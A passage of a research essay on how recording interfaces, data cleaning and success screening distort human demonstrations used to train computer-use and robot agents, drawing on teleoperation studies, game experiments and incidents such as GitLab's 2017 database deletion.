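Later work complicates the idea that a demonstrator must know no more than the agent. In *Look Before You Move*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a scripted program to teach a simulated robot to find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. The program could read the object's exact position from the simulator, but it had to act through the agent's high-level commands, such as choosing a point in the camera image to drive to. They tried three versions of this teacher, each supplying 28,480 training examples, and also trained an agent on 152,478 examples converted from planned robot paths.

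| Source of the examples | Success of the trained agent |
|---|---|
| Planned paths, converted into the agent's commands | 38.8% |
| Teacher that moves closer to the target | 46.3% |
| Teacher that also keeps the target in view | 65.5% |
| Teacher that also looks for a target it has lost from view | 69.6% |

All three teachers knew where the target was, but the better ones also searched for it, as an agent without this knowledge would have to. The key seems to be whether the agent could have found a basis for the action in its own view. An employee who already knows that a project is running could open its status file before sparing the project's contents, so that the recording contains a reason the agent can use.

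The simplest teacher also did better than the converted paths with less than a fifth as many examples, which supports choosing actions in the agent's own terms. But the converted paths came from a different planner, so the conversion may not explain the whole difference. The teacher was also scripted, so the result doesn't show whether an interface would disturb a person's working habits.

### Turning events into actions

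The recorded action can be wrong even when the observation is right. Many teams let people use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, then convert the log into actions. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) collected 48 recordings of hired professionals, averaging 5,831 events each. They merged successive key presses and scrolls, and combined any two clicks less than a tenth of a second apart into a double click, which left an average of 981 actions per recording.

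Agents need even shorter recordings. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 22,625 tasks that people recorded on their own computers. A background program captured video of the screen, every mouse movement and every key press. A typical task produced thousands of these mouse and keyboard events. The team's software joined key presses into text, added up scrolls in the same direction, and kept only the start and end of each mouse movement. The final recordings averaged 18.6 steps.

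Each step then needs the screen the person saw when she decided. In the video frame at the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be. OpenCUA's software avoids this by going back to when the mouse began to move and taking the last visibly different frame before that. The Anthropic patent deals with a related problem by saving the screen before the click takes effect, but that alone wouldn't hide the pointer.

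In one example from *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the software pairs the action of typing "GITHUB" with a screenshot in which the search box already contains "gi". The mismatch matters little for this system, which turns a recording into written guidance for another model, but a model trained to copy the recorded actions could learn to finish words that someone else has started.

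Going back to an earlier frame can cause its own error. Suppose the employee rests the pointer on a file until a small label shows its owner, and then clicks. A frame from before the pointer moved wouldn't include the label she acted on. The conversion would have hidden information from the agent that the recording could have shown it.

Cleaning up typed text can also remove part of a decision. ShowUI-Aloha's software applies each Backspace to the typed text, so its cleaned log contains only the final version. If the employee types the name of the live database, notices, and replaces it with the name of an old backup, the log will contain only the backup's name. The same loss occurs at the agent's own prompt even without cleaning, because the interface receives only the finished `delete_file` call.

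### Reasons that a model adds later

OpenCUA's models learned little from screens and actions alone. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained directly on about 27,000 recordings completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write reasoning for each step, including plans and comments on earlier mistakes. Their largest model, trained with this reasoning, completed 45.0% of the tasks in a corrected version of the test. That model was also bigger and had more training data, so the reasoning explains only some of the gain, but the team found in separate comparisons that it was an important part.

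The person who made the recording didn't write this reasoning. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) describes a similar procedure for an agent called PC Agent-E. Two people recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in one day, spending about three minutes on each. For every step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the task, the screenshot, the earlier actions with the reasons it had already written for them, and the action the person took next. It then wrote the thought that supposedly led to that action.

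Because the model is given the action before it writes the reason, it can produce a plausible reason for any action, including a mistake. Suppose the employee keeps her colleague's file because she remembers a conversation about it. The model has no access to that conversation, so it might write that she kept the file because it looks recent. An agent trained on that explanation could learn to keep recent files and delete the colleague's older ones. The explanation also makes the missing information harder to notice, because it fills what would otherwise be an obvious gap in the recording.

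He and colleagues also asked Claude for other sensible actions at each recorded step and added those to the training data, for a total of about 27,000 examples. Going by the published lengths of the recordings, people supplied at most 3,635 of these, or about 13%. This worked well for building a skilled agent, and PC Agent-E scored 10% higher in relative terms than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a test of Windows tasks. But anyone who used the full training set as a base distribution of human behaviour would mostly be sampling Claude's behaviour.

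### Screening for success

Teams usually want demonstrations of tasks done correctly, so they remove the failures. *Work2Skill* (2026) presents 350 recordings of computer tasks and a method for turning them into written instructions for agents. It excluded tasks that people couldn't validly complete, then discarded any recording that was incomplete, omitted a key operation or ended in the wrong state. This makes sense for writing instructions, but the remaining recordings can't show how often people fail or what they do when a task turns out to be impossible.

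Other teams screened their data earlier. Habitat-Web accepted a navigation run only if the robot had come within a metre of the object, and set no limit on how long the worker took. Ramrakhya and colleagues report that the workers' failure rate falls to zero without the 500-step limit, but the check guaranteed that result. PC Agent-E's annotators could discard recordings they disliked or rewrite the task to match what they had done. If the employee set out to clear forty files and gave up after thirty, she could change the task to "clear thirty files", and the recording would show her completing a task nobody had asked for.

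Screening can also remove the people who acted most sensibly. Suppose 100 employees are each asked to delete old backups, and half of them check that the newest one opens before deleting the rest. The newest backup is broken in one case out of five. Of the 50 who check, 40 find a working backup and delete the others, while 10 find a broken one and stop. The 50 who don't check all delete the old backups, and 10 of them destroy the last good copy.

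If recordings were kept only when the employee freed some space, 90 would remain and the 10 in which the employee stopped would be discarded. The share who deleted without checking would rise from 50% to 56%. More seriously, every remaining recording of a check would end in a deletion. A model trained on these recordings would see no one change course because of what a check revealed, and might learn to open the newest backup and then delete the others regardless of what it found.

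A better test would also check whether a working backup survived. That would remove the 10 destructive recordings, but recordings of people who stopped would still fail unless the test counted stopping as a success. OpenCUA and PC Agent-E both give their agents an action for declaring that a task has failed. If a team keeps only completed tasks, its agent will see few examples of when a person would use that action.

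### What tidying can remove

Someone who is unsure about deleting a file may pause, reread it, or start the deletion and back out. In a log, these look like idle time, a repeated step and a mistake, all of which cleaning removes. A cleaned recording may therefore lose the visible signs of care. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result.

OpenCUA's treatment of errors could keep an agent from learning to reread a file. The team deliberately accepted recordings with mistakes, because an agent trained only on perfect work doesn't learn to recover from errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screens before and after each step, and training skips any step that the model marks as incorrect or redundant. A skipped mistake can still appear in the history of later steps, so the agent can learn to correct it. But rereading a file changes nothing on the server, so the model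 could easily mark it as redundant, and training would then skip it.

Cleaning rules can protect some of this behaviour. *Work2Skill* tells the model that writes its instructions to leave out retries and idle actions unless they teach recovery, but to keep visible checks, such as reopening a page to confirm that a change has been saved. In one test, agents had to book a restaurant and save two alternatives. The agent with *Work2Skill*'s instructions refreshed the page to check that its changes had lasted, while agents with two other kinds of guidance failed that requirement. This was a single case. The rule best suits checks that confirm a result, and it might not protect a second look at a file that the person then deletes anyway.

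That kind of check is easy to lose because it often doesn't change the outcome. If the newest backup works, an employee who checks it before deleting the older ones leaves the same files on the disk as one who doesn't check. A filter that removes steps with no effect would make their recordings identical.

Pauses are harder to interpret. In Habitat-Web's object-carrying task, every 50 milliseconds without a key press counted as an action, and the recordings contain a lot of standing still. Ramrakhya and colleagues think the workers were probably planning their next moves. The navigation task had no action for waiting, so pauses there would not have appeared in the training data. A pause could also mean that someone was looking at her phone, and an agent gains little from copying the wait itself. But pauses can help a researcher work out which decisions people found difficult, for example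 if an employee hesitates before deleting the company's last backup but not before deleting a temporary file.

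## How does the interface change what people can do?

The interface has already affected how well a person could do the task before anyone cleans the recording. Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*. They had 16 people guide a surgical instrument to five targets inside a model eye. Three were eye surgeons, six were trainees and seven had no surgical training. Each person did the task both by hand and with a pen-shaped controller that steered a robot holding the same instrument.

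In the four main trials with the robot and the four by hand, everyone reached all five targets without injuring the simulated eye. But by the fourth trial, people took a median of 111 seconds with the robot, compared with 37 by hand, and made 58 separate movements instead of about 16. The equal success rates don't show that people were as precise with one method as with the other, because the task was easy and had no time limit.

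The robot's speed limit probably explains only part of the extra time, although Hoxha and colleagues attribute much of it to the robot. Its joints turned at no more than 1.5 degrees per second, while people reached about 14 by hand. But commands hit the robot's limit only 6% of the time on one turning joint and 12% on the other. For about 40% of a trial, people were neither aiming the instrument nor inserting it. They also pressed the aiming button about 29 times per trial, when five targets should require five to ten presses.

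An interface can reduce people's skill in four ways. They may see or feel less than usual, the controls may be awkward, the timing may be different, or they may lack practice. Most studies change several of these at once, so the few that isolate one are especially useful.

### Losing sight and touch

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people depend on familiar visual cues. They built a browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout, rules or shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version, knowing only that they should finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

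| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of the key, door, enemy and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
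| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Redrawing the game also changed what people tried. Nearly everyone who played the original reached the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With every cue removed, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve this version only by memorising it. If the 20-minute average leaves out the people who quit, it understates the difficulty.

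Dubey and colleagues also trained a learning agent on a simpler game with similar changes. Plain blocks, decoys and a confusing background did not significantly affect its performance. Only the mismatched platforms slowed it down, nearly doubling the number of steps it took. An engineer who tests an interface only with an agent could therefore miss how hard it has become for people.

The sizes of these effects won't carry over to the server, because the players had to work out what the game was about, while the employee already knows what a backup is. But without the file manager's column of dates, she may not be able to tell last week's file from one that is five years old.

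Robot operators often lose their sense of touch as well. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, asked 12 people to press one of two buttons, 1 cm apart, without looking, first with a bare finger and then by steering a robot finger. The controls always passed on the overall force, and a pad of 32 small bumps under the operator's fingertip could also reproduce the pattern of contact.

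With a bare finger, people moved almost straight to the button. When they steered the robot with the pad switched off, they invented methods such as pressing at various points until the right button went down. A coarser signal, with all the bumps rising together, made them faster, but they often overshot and had to turn back. The full pattern wasn't significantly faster than the coarser signal, but it brought their movements closest to those of a bare finger, so completion time alone would have missed much of the improvement.

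People who can't feel contact may also misjudge how hard to push. *HapticWorld* (2026), which describes a robot simulator, reports that operators without this feedback used forces both above and below the normal range.

Restoring some touch doesn't always improve performance. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026) had 16 pairs of people steer two humanoid robots to lift a crate and turn it over. The operators always had video, and in some rounds they also felt vibrations on their fingers, heard sounds, or both when the robots touched something. All 32 people ranked vibration above sound, but the researchers found no difference in completion time or failures between the conditions.

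That result does not rule out a moderate benefit, because the study could reliably detect only a change of about 45% or more in completion time. The vibrations also conveyed less information than Kota and colleagues' pad. They indicated which finger was touching and roughly how firmly, but not the shape of the contact. The partners could make up for some of the missing information by watching and talking.

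A narrow or badly placed view causes similar trouble. *SPOT* (2026) compares three displays for steering a humanoid robot: a first-person view, a third-person view and a new display meant to improve the operator's sense of space. In a task where something dropped unexpectedly, the seven beginners took an average of 35.8 seconds with the first-person view, 28.1 with the third-person view and 21.3 with the new display. For pressing a light switch, the results include no time for beginners using the third-person view, which may mean none of them managed it, while the three experienced operators took 16.9 seconds with that view.

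### Awkward controls

Dubey and colleagues also tested the effect of controls alone. In one version, they kept the original screen but reversed the arrow keys, so that pressing left moved the figure right. Players' average time rose from 1.8 minutes to about 3 because their habits no longer suited the keys.

Robot controls vary much more than this. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a scissor-shaped device whose handles open and close with the robot's gripper. It compares the device with GELLO, in which the operator moves a small copy of the robot's arm, and with a pair of virtual-reality (VR) controllers that close the gripper with a trigger. Three people who had never operated a robot used every interface on four tasks, in random order, with three 10-minute sessions for each combination of interface and task. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

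| Task | GELLO | VR controllers | FOMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash a dish | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| Open a zipped pouch | 68% | 47% | 82% |
| Turn a tube and insert it | 35% | 14% | 65% |
| Move two fragile chips | 45% | 2% | 67% |

Shen and colleagues attribute FOMI's lead in this comparison to the direct match between the handles and the gripper, and to mechanical stops that let the operator feel when the gripper command had reached its limit. With a trigger, people apparently found it hard to close the gripper just enough to hold a chip without breaking it. A better sense of touch doesn't explain the lead, because the operators couldn't feel the objects through FOMI in this comparison.

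FOMI can also be used without a robot, as a hand tool with a camera attached. The same three people completed 641 attempts this way, compared with 303 through the robot in the same amount of collection time. Without the robot, they could feel the force of contact through the handles, so the comparison combines the effects of losing the sense of touch and working through a robot.

These results are less certain than they look, because the hundreds of attempts came from only three people. If FOMI and GELLO were equally good, and each person was equally likely to do better with either, all three would still do better with the same device a quarter of the time by chance. The gap in average successes per session, 8.4 against 7.1, could easily change with other operators, and Shen and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to generalise from.

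People using the VR controllers succeeded with the chips in 2 of 94 attempts. This is harder to attribute to chance, since the same people washed dishes quite reliably with the same controllers. But the result comes from one VR setup, and a gentler trigger might have done much better.

In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten people on five tasks. Participants moved a robot's arm in three ways: by pulling it along with a handle (DexDirect), by moving a tracked smartphone (TeleDex), and by moving their own arm in front of a camera (AnyTeleop). The robot, the view and the finger controls stayed the same. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and gave people one minute to practise each task before a timed round of two or three minutes.

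People completed 481 attempts with the handle, 151 with the phone and 28 with the camera. With ten people, a unanimous result would arise by chance only about once in 500 studies, so a large difference is more trustworthy here than in a study of three. But the participants were beginners in their first few minutes of use, and Kim and colleagues were testing a device they had designed.

With the camera version, people succeeded in about half their attempts to turn a rotating platform and move a cube from it, but they never managed to erase a whiteboard or type three letters on a keyboard. Video of the sessions suggests that people couldn't judge how far the robot's hand was from the whiteboard, and that the robot responded too late for a quick key press, so it often typed the same letter repeatedly. Kim and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the controls, the delay and the feel of contact,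 and these failures probably involved all three.

Controls can also force people to do one thing at a time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) timed operators using a mobile robot to pick up an object from the floor and place it on a table behind the robot. When operators had to switch their hand controllers between the robot's arms, waist, head and wheels, the median time was 35.7 seconds. When software positioned the waist and the operator's headset steered the head and wheels, the median fell to 16.7 seconds.

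An employee who deletes forty files through the agent's interface, one call at a time, could mistype a file name in any of those calls.

### Delays, and games that wait

When a robot responds late, the operator can't tell whether her last movement was enough. She may overshoot and have to come back, or stop after every movement to see what happened. In Maniformer's simulated task, people moved a robot's hand to a target 2 cm across. The average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds with an added delay of 0.2 seconds, and to 62 seconds with 0.8 seconds. Reducing the total delay below about 0.1 seconds made little difference.

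People adapt to delay partly by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot drove it more slowly as the delay grew, apparently to keep it under control. Their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Operators can compensate for delay by slowing down, but only if the objects they are handling stay in place until they are ready. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports tests of a humanoid robot with added delay, at ten trials per task. With the delay, stacking cubes took 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6, but the share of moving ping-pong balls that the operator returned fell from 80% to 20%.

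Better information can offset some of the effect of delay. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) describes an experiment in which 41 students moved objects with a delayed robot. When they received a touch cue without delay, their performance didn't differ significantly from that of people working with no delay.

An agent can also learn an operator's pauses and corrections. Maniformer trained robot models on sets of 100 demonstrations, replacing up to 80% of them with recordings that contained pauses and detours. The models smoothed out more than half of the extra jerkiness but kept about 90% of the extra distance. With the highest share of detours, the trained robot took 29% longer to finish. A robot trained this way can keep making an operator's corrections after the delay that caused them is gone.

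Changed timing can also make people perform better than usual. In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four amateur players on 20 Atari games. These games normally run at 60 frames per second, and people take about a quarter of a second to react, so a player's response arrives about 15 frames late. In this study, the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could also hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames per second.

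The researchers compared the players' average scores in 15-minute trials with averages from two earlier studies, in which people had played at full speed.

| Game | Full speed, two earlier studies | Game waits for the player |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 31 and 32 | 440 |
| *Road Runner* | 7,845 in both | 78,655 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 in both | 8,335 |
| *Seaquest* | 20,182 and 42,055 | 52,774 |
| *Freeway* | 29.6 in both | 31.1 |
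| *Enduro* | 310 and 861 | 336 |

In *Breakout*, where the player must get a paddle under a moving ball, the score was about 14 times higher. *Freeway* had little room for improvement, since the world record is 34. *Enduro* scores showed no clear gain, perhaps because less of a slowed game fits into 15 minutes, though one player reached 4,886 in a two-hour session.

These comparisons are rough, because the earlier studies tested different people and may have used slightly different versions of the games. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) also reports higher-scoring games in *Atari-HEAD* than in the Atari Grand Challenge, a collection of ordinary play by volunteers of mixed ability. Differences between the players could explain part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold one.

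The higher scores are an advantage for training a skilled agent, though the paused games are a misleading record of how people play, because the players had unlimited time to think about each frame. The server agent's interface also waits for the next call, but this doesn't help the employee clear old files, because her file manager waits too. It would matter in an emergency, such as a faulty program filling the disk. If a test environment froze the program between her calls, she could investigate calmly when she would normally have to act at once.

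### Practice and plateaus

People usually perform worst with a new interface on the first day they use it. Researchers track their improvement with a learning curve, which plots a measure such as completion time against the number of attempts. The curve typically changes quickly at first and then flattens.

In Hoxha and colleagues' eye-surgery task, people using the robot became about 27 seconds faster with each trial relative to their times by hand, and they were still improving at the fourth and final trial. Graves and colleagues' pairs became 19% faster at the harder part of the crate task in each of four rounds, so their times roughly halved. Six operators in the Maniformer study collected data continuously for five to seven weeks, and their rates rose from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030.

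Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had one minute of practice, which is very little by comparison. An interface that is easy to pick up would do better in such a test even if people became faster with another after a month. *Smooth Operator* (2026), which compares ways of converting a person's hand movements into a robot's, found that people sped up as they got used to each method, and warns that this learning can hide real differences between methods in small studies.

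Practice also changes how people work. The Maniformer team's records show that beginners tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators move several at once. A dataset collected during people's first hour with the interface may therefore lack methods they would use a month later.

Datasets differ greatly in how long each demonstrator spent using the interface. If WebGPT's five busiest contractors made half of its demonstrations, each spent about 155 hours in the text browser. That would be plenty of time to get past the initial awkwardness, and also to form habits they might not have had in an ordinary browser.

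A person whose performance has plateaued gains little from more of the same practice, but she may still be able to improve. In a small pilot study, *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), one operator received feedback on the quality of each demonstration in one task but not in another. Without feedback, the operator improved less steadily and often levelled off at a lower standard. The two tasks were different, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the common experience of practising a mistake until it feels normal.

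A learning curve can also be flat because of the equipment. In the eye-surgery study, practice made no detectable difference to how fast the instrument moved or how wide an area it covered, because the robot's joints limited both. Completion times were still falling, so people were still learning even though those two curves were flat.

Performance on different parts of one job can also level off at different times. *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) reports that beginners who steered a robot through 20 procedures soon became quick at attaching and detaching instruments, but did not clearly get faster at moving the whole robot into position. A single learning curve for the full procedure would have combined the two.

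A plateau in completion time does not mean that people are working as they normally would. Suppose the employee needs 20 minutes to clear a folder on her first attempt at the agent's prompt, 12 on her second, and 9 on every attempt after the sixth. She needs 4 minutes in the file manager. Practice has removed 11 minutes of the difference, and the remaining 5 probably come from the interface. She may have reached 9 minutes by learning to guess a file's age from its name, which she never does in the file manager.

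### Slower work and missing strategies

An interface might make everything harder by the same amount, or it might rule out particular ways of doing a task. These two effects can look the same in an average. People using Shen and colleagues' VR controllers succeeded 34% of the time overall, but they succeeded 83% of the time with the dish and almost never with the chips.

A loss of skill that is equal across all actions does less damage to a record of human choices. For example, the ten ways of clearing the server are ranked by gigabytes freed per minute. If each took three times as long at the agent's prompt and people still chose them equally often, every score would fall to a third, but the ranking would stay the same and a quantilizer would still draw from the same two actions.

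This holds only if the loss is very even. If everything takes three times as long, a 5-minute method takes 15 minutes, which most people would tolerate, but a 40-minute method takes two hours. People may abandon the longest methods first, as many players in Dubey and colleagues' study abandoned the hardest version of the game.

Other methods disappear because the interface doesn't support them. With only the agent's three tools, the employee can't compress last year's logs or move old backups to cheaper storage. If the people who would have done those things spread evenly over the other eight methods, each method's share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. Deleting the backups without checking would then make up 12.5 of the top 20 percentage points, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would skip the check 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The rate would rise because some people who lost a safe option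 would switch to the dangerous one, even though they are no less careful than before.

An interface can also prevent people from using a strategy while their success rate stays high. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that operators find it difficult to rotate an object within a robot's hand by ordinary teleoperation. An operator who can't do this may put the object down and pick it up again at a better angle. The recording counts as a success, but it doesn't show the in-hand rotation that most people would do with their own fingers.

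The employee can't sort by date at the agent's prompt, so she has to pick out old files by their names. If her colleagues do the same, an agent trained on their recordings will have no examples of anyone choosing files by age. Slow work is visible in a recording's timestamps, but nothing in the recording shows that the interface kept people from using another method.

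## Does the interface make people more or less careful?

Even after an employee has learned to clear a server through the agent's interface, she may be more or less careful there than in her file manager. "Care" covers at least three things, and an interface can improve one while making another worse.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides unintended errors into two main groups. In a slip, a person has the right plan but does something else, such as pressing the wrong button. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. HSE treats deliberate rule-breaking separately and observes that people who cut corners usually mean well and want to get the job done efficiently. Such rule-breaking is close to the third meaning of care, how much risk a person knowingly accepts.

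| | Example on the server |
|---|---|
| Slip | She means to delete `backup_2023` and types `backup_2025` |
| Mistake | She deletes the older backups because she wrongly believes that software tests the newest one every night |
| Accepted risk | She knows the newest backup might be broken and deletes the older ones anyway |

The agent's three tools could affect slips, misjudgments and risk-taking in different ways. Typing every file name allows slips that dragging icons doesn't. Without a column of dates, the demonstrator is more likely to misjudge which files are old. But permanent deletion may make her less willing to take a risk. These three effects are hard to separate in a recording, which would contain exactly the same calls for the last two rows of the table.

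According to HSE, slips are common in familiar work that people can do without concentrating. Training doesn't eliminate them, but better design makes them rarer. Mistakes tend to happen when a task is new or the training was poor, and people fall back on rules they remember from similar situations. An operator in her first week at the agent's prompt might assume that `delete_file` moves a file to the trash, as deleting does in her file manager. A few months later she would know better, but she might work so quickly that she types the wrong name without noticing. This prediction is based on general guidance on workplace errors, not on measurements.

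### The wrong database

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an accident at a terminal, which resembles the server agent's prompt in that commands and replies are plain text and there is no trash. GitLab hosts software projects. Its website ran on a primary database server, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, and a secondary one, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, which held a copy in case the primary failed. The accident unfolded as follows:

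1. At about 23:00 UTC, heavy load left the secondary too far behind to catch up. To repair it, someone had to empty its data folder and copy the whole database across from the primary. An engineer emptied the correct folder and started the copying program.
2. The program hung and printed nothing useful, even though the engineer had asked for detailed messages. After a few tries, it reported that the primary wasn't allowing enough connections.
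3. The engineers raised that limit. The database then refused to restart because another setting, almost a year old, was far too high. They lowered it, and the database restarted.
4. The copying program hung again without explanation. This was normal, because it waits silently until the primary starts sending data. But neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made that clear, and a colleague who knew wasn't around.
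5. At about 23:30, an engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left files in the secondary's folder and decided to empty it again. The program normally prints an error when files are in the way. It had printed none, but the engineer wasn't sure what that meant.
6. The engineer ran the deletion on the primary, thinking it was the secondary, and stopped it a second or two after noticing. About 300 GB had already gone.

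Step 5 was a mistake because the plan relied on a wrong explanation for why the program produced no output. The plan would have done little harm on the secondary, which needed a fresh copy anyway. Step 6 was a slip. HSE warns that an accident doesn't always fit a single category, and this one would not have happened without both errors.

The engineers don't seem to have been careless in the everyday sense. They had worked through several possible causes and used a diagnostic tool to see what the program was waiting for. But the terminal gave them little to check their beliefs against. The servers' addresses differed by one digit, and one of GitLab's planned fixes was to make each machine's prompt identify the machine more clearly.

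The safeguards against the engineers' mistakes failed as well. The daily backups didn't exist, because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error every time. It reported these errors by email, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails. The cloud provider's backups were switched off for the database servers. GitLab restored the database from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for a test. Without it, the newest copy would have been almost 24 hours old. GitLab estimates that it still lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

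The engineer noticed almost at once, so a trash folder would have made the accident a minor interruption. GitLab drew a similar conclusion and focused on making recovery easier and showing engineers which machine they were using, rather than on blocking dangerous commands.

Whether files can be recovered also affects what counts as careful. An employee can reasonably drag forty files to the trash after a quick look, because she has a month to get them back. If she works just as quickly with `delete_file`, she takes a much larger risk. Her speed in the file manager would therefore be a poor guide to how much risk she is willing to accept.

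### A mistyped command and an approved payment

Amazon's storage service S3, on which many websites depend, failed in one region a month later because of a slip. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorised employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from the system behind S3's billing, but entered one part of the command incorrectly. The tool removed many more servers than intended, including some that supported the index of everything stored in that region. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal there.

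The tool had no check on the size of the request. AWS changed it to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any request that would leave a system with too few. Slowness helps because people often notice a slip just after making it, as GitLab's engineer did. The server agent's `delete_file` tool happens to provide some of this protection because each call deletes only one file. The employee might make more slips with it than she would with a mouse, but each would do less damage than deleting the wrong forty files at once.

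In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but instead sent them the full principal of the loans, which wasn't due. According to the trial court's findings in 2021, staff had to fill in three fields of the payment software to keep the principal inside the bank, but they filled in only one. The three people who had to approve the payment did so, all believing that one field was enough.

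A second reviewer is good at catching slips, because a colleague is unlikely to make the same typing error. Review is less effective against a mistake that everyone shares. When Citibank made its mistaken Revlon wire transfer, the result was apparently easier to recognise as an error than the screen that produced it. Law360's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court ruled for Citibank, partly because the surprising early repayment should have alerted the lenders to a problem.

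A display can also cause a mistake by leaving something out. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, discusses the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Their display didn't include its rate of climb, so during combat they had to calculate it themselves from readings taken at different times.

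These accidents happened in the tools people used for their ordinary work, so ordinary behaviour includes serious errors too. An agent's interface can add more by removing a safeguard that exists outside the screen. If the company's staff normally ask a colleague before deleting backups, but the person recording the demonstrations works alone, the recordings will include mistakes that a colleague would have caught.

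### Roads and simulators

Accidents are less useful for studying the risks people knowingly take, because most of these risks turn out fine and nobody investigates them. A better test is to give people the same choice in two settings. For example, researchers can compare how a person drives on a road and in a simulator.

In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021), 28 people drove a Citroën C3 around a private track and, a few weeks later, drove the same track in a simulator with a moving cabin. Another 13 people used only the simulator. Everyone drove ten laps, keeping to speeds given by a recorded voice. Twice, while the car was going 60 km/h, a gym ball a metre wide suddenly crossed the road in front of it. The researchers presented the two sessions as separate studies so that the ball would still surprise people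 in the second.

When the road was clear, people kept similar speeds in the car and the simulator, and their heart and breathing rates matched. When the ball appeared, their heart rates rose by about 5 beats per minute in the real car, and they showed stress only there. Yet braking responses were 20% more frequent in the simulator. Drivers of the real car still averaged about 7 km/h less around the ball than people who used only the simulator.

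The simulator made people more cautious by some measures and less cautious by others. The lack of stress is a clearer result, but it may not apply to the server, because a driver could hurt herself in a real car, while the employee is physically safe in both her file manager and the agent's interface.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that compared simulators directly with road driving. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. According to *Beyond Basics*, a simulator has absolute validity if measures such as speed don't differ statistically from those on the road. It has relative validity if the measures differ but a factor such as alcohol changes them similarly in both settings. The agent's interface might have only relative validity. For example, people might check files less often there than in a file manager,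 but still check important files more often than trivial ones.

People seem to keep some of their checking habits in a simulator. Meuleners and Fraser assessed 47 drivers on the road and in a simulator for *A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator*. They found no statistical difference in how people checked their mirrors, looked left and right, chose their speed at intersections, or obeyed traffic lights and stop signs. Checking a mirror is similar to opening a backup before deleting the others, because both take a little effort and usually reveal nothing alarming. But a null result with 47 people doesn't prove that the rates were equal. The researchers were also scoring the drivers, which may have encouraged everyone to check their mirrors.

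Even if the averages match, the same people may not be careful in both settings. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and drove two simulators. Results from the two simulators largely matched, but the drivers' errors on the road had little relation to their errors in the simulators. If the same is true of work on servers, the employees who skip checks at the agent's prompt may be careful in their file managers, and a team that removed its sloppiest operators from the data could be removing the wrong people.

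### Driving a real car from a distance

Remote driving is more like deleting real files through an agent's interface than driving in a simulator is, because only the driver is out of danger. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a test in which people drove a vehicle from its driver's seat and from remote stations that either did or did not reproduce its movements. Speed, steering and acceleration were all significantly higher when people drove remotely, and reproducing the movements made no significant difference.

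*Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), from DLR, Germany's aerospace centre, reports the same three-way comparison at low speeds. Driving performance and the driver's experience were both significantly worse when people drove remotely.

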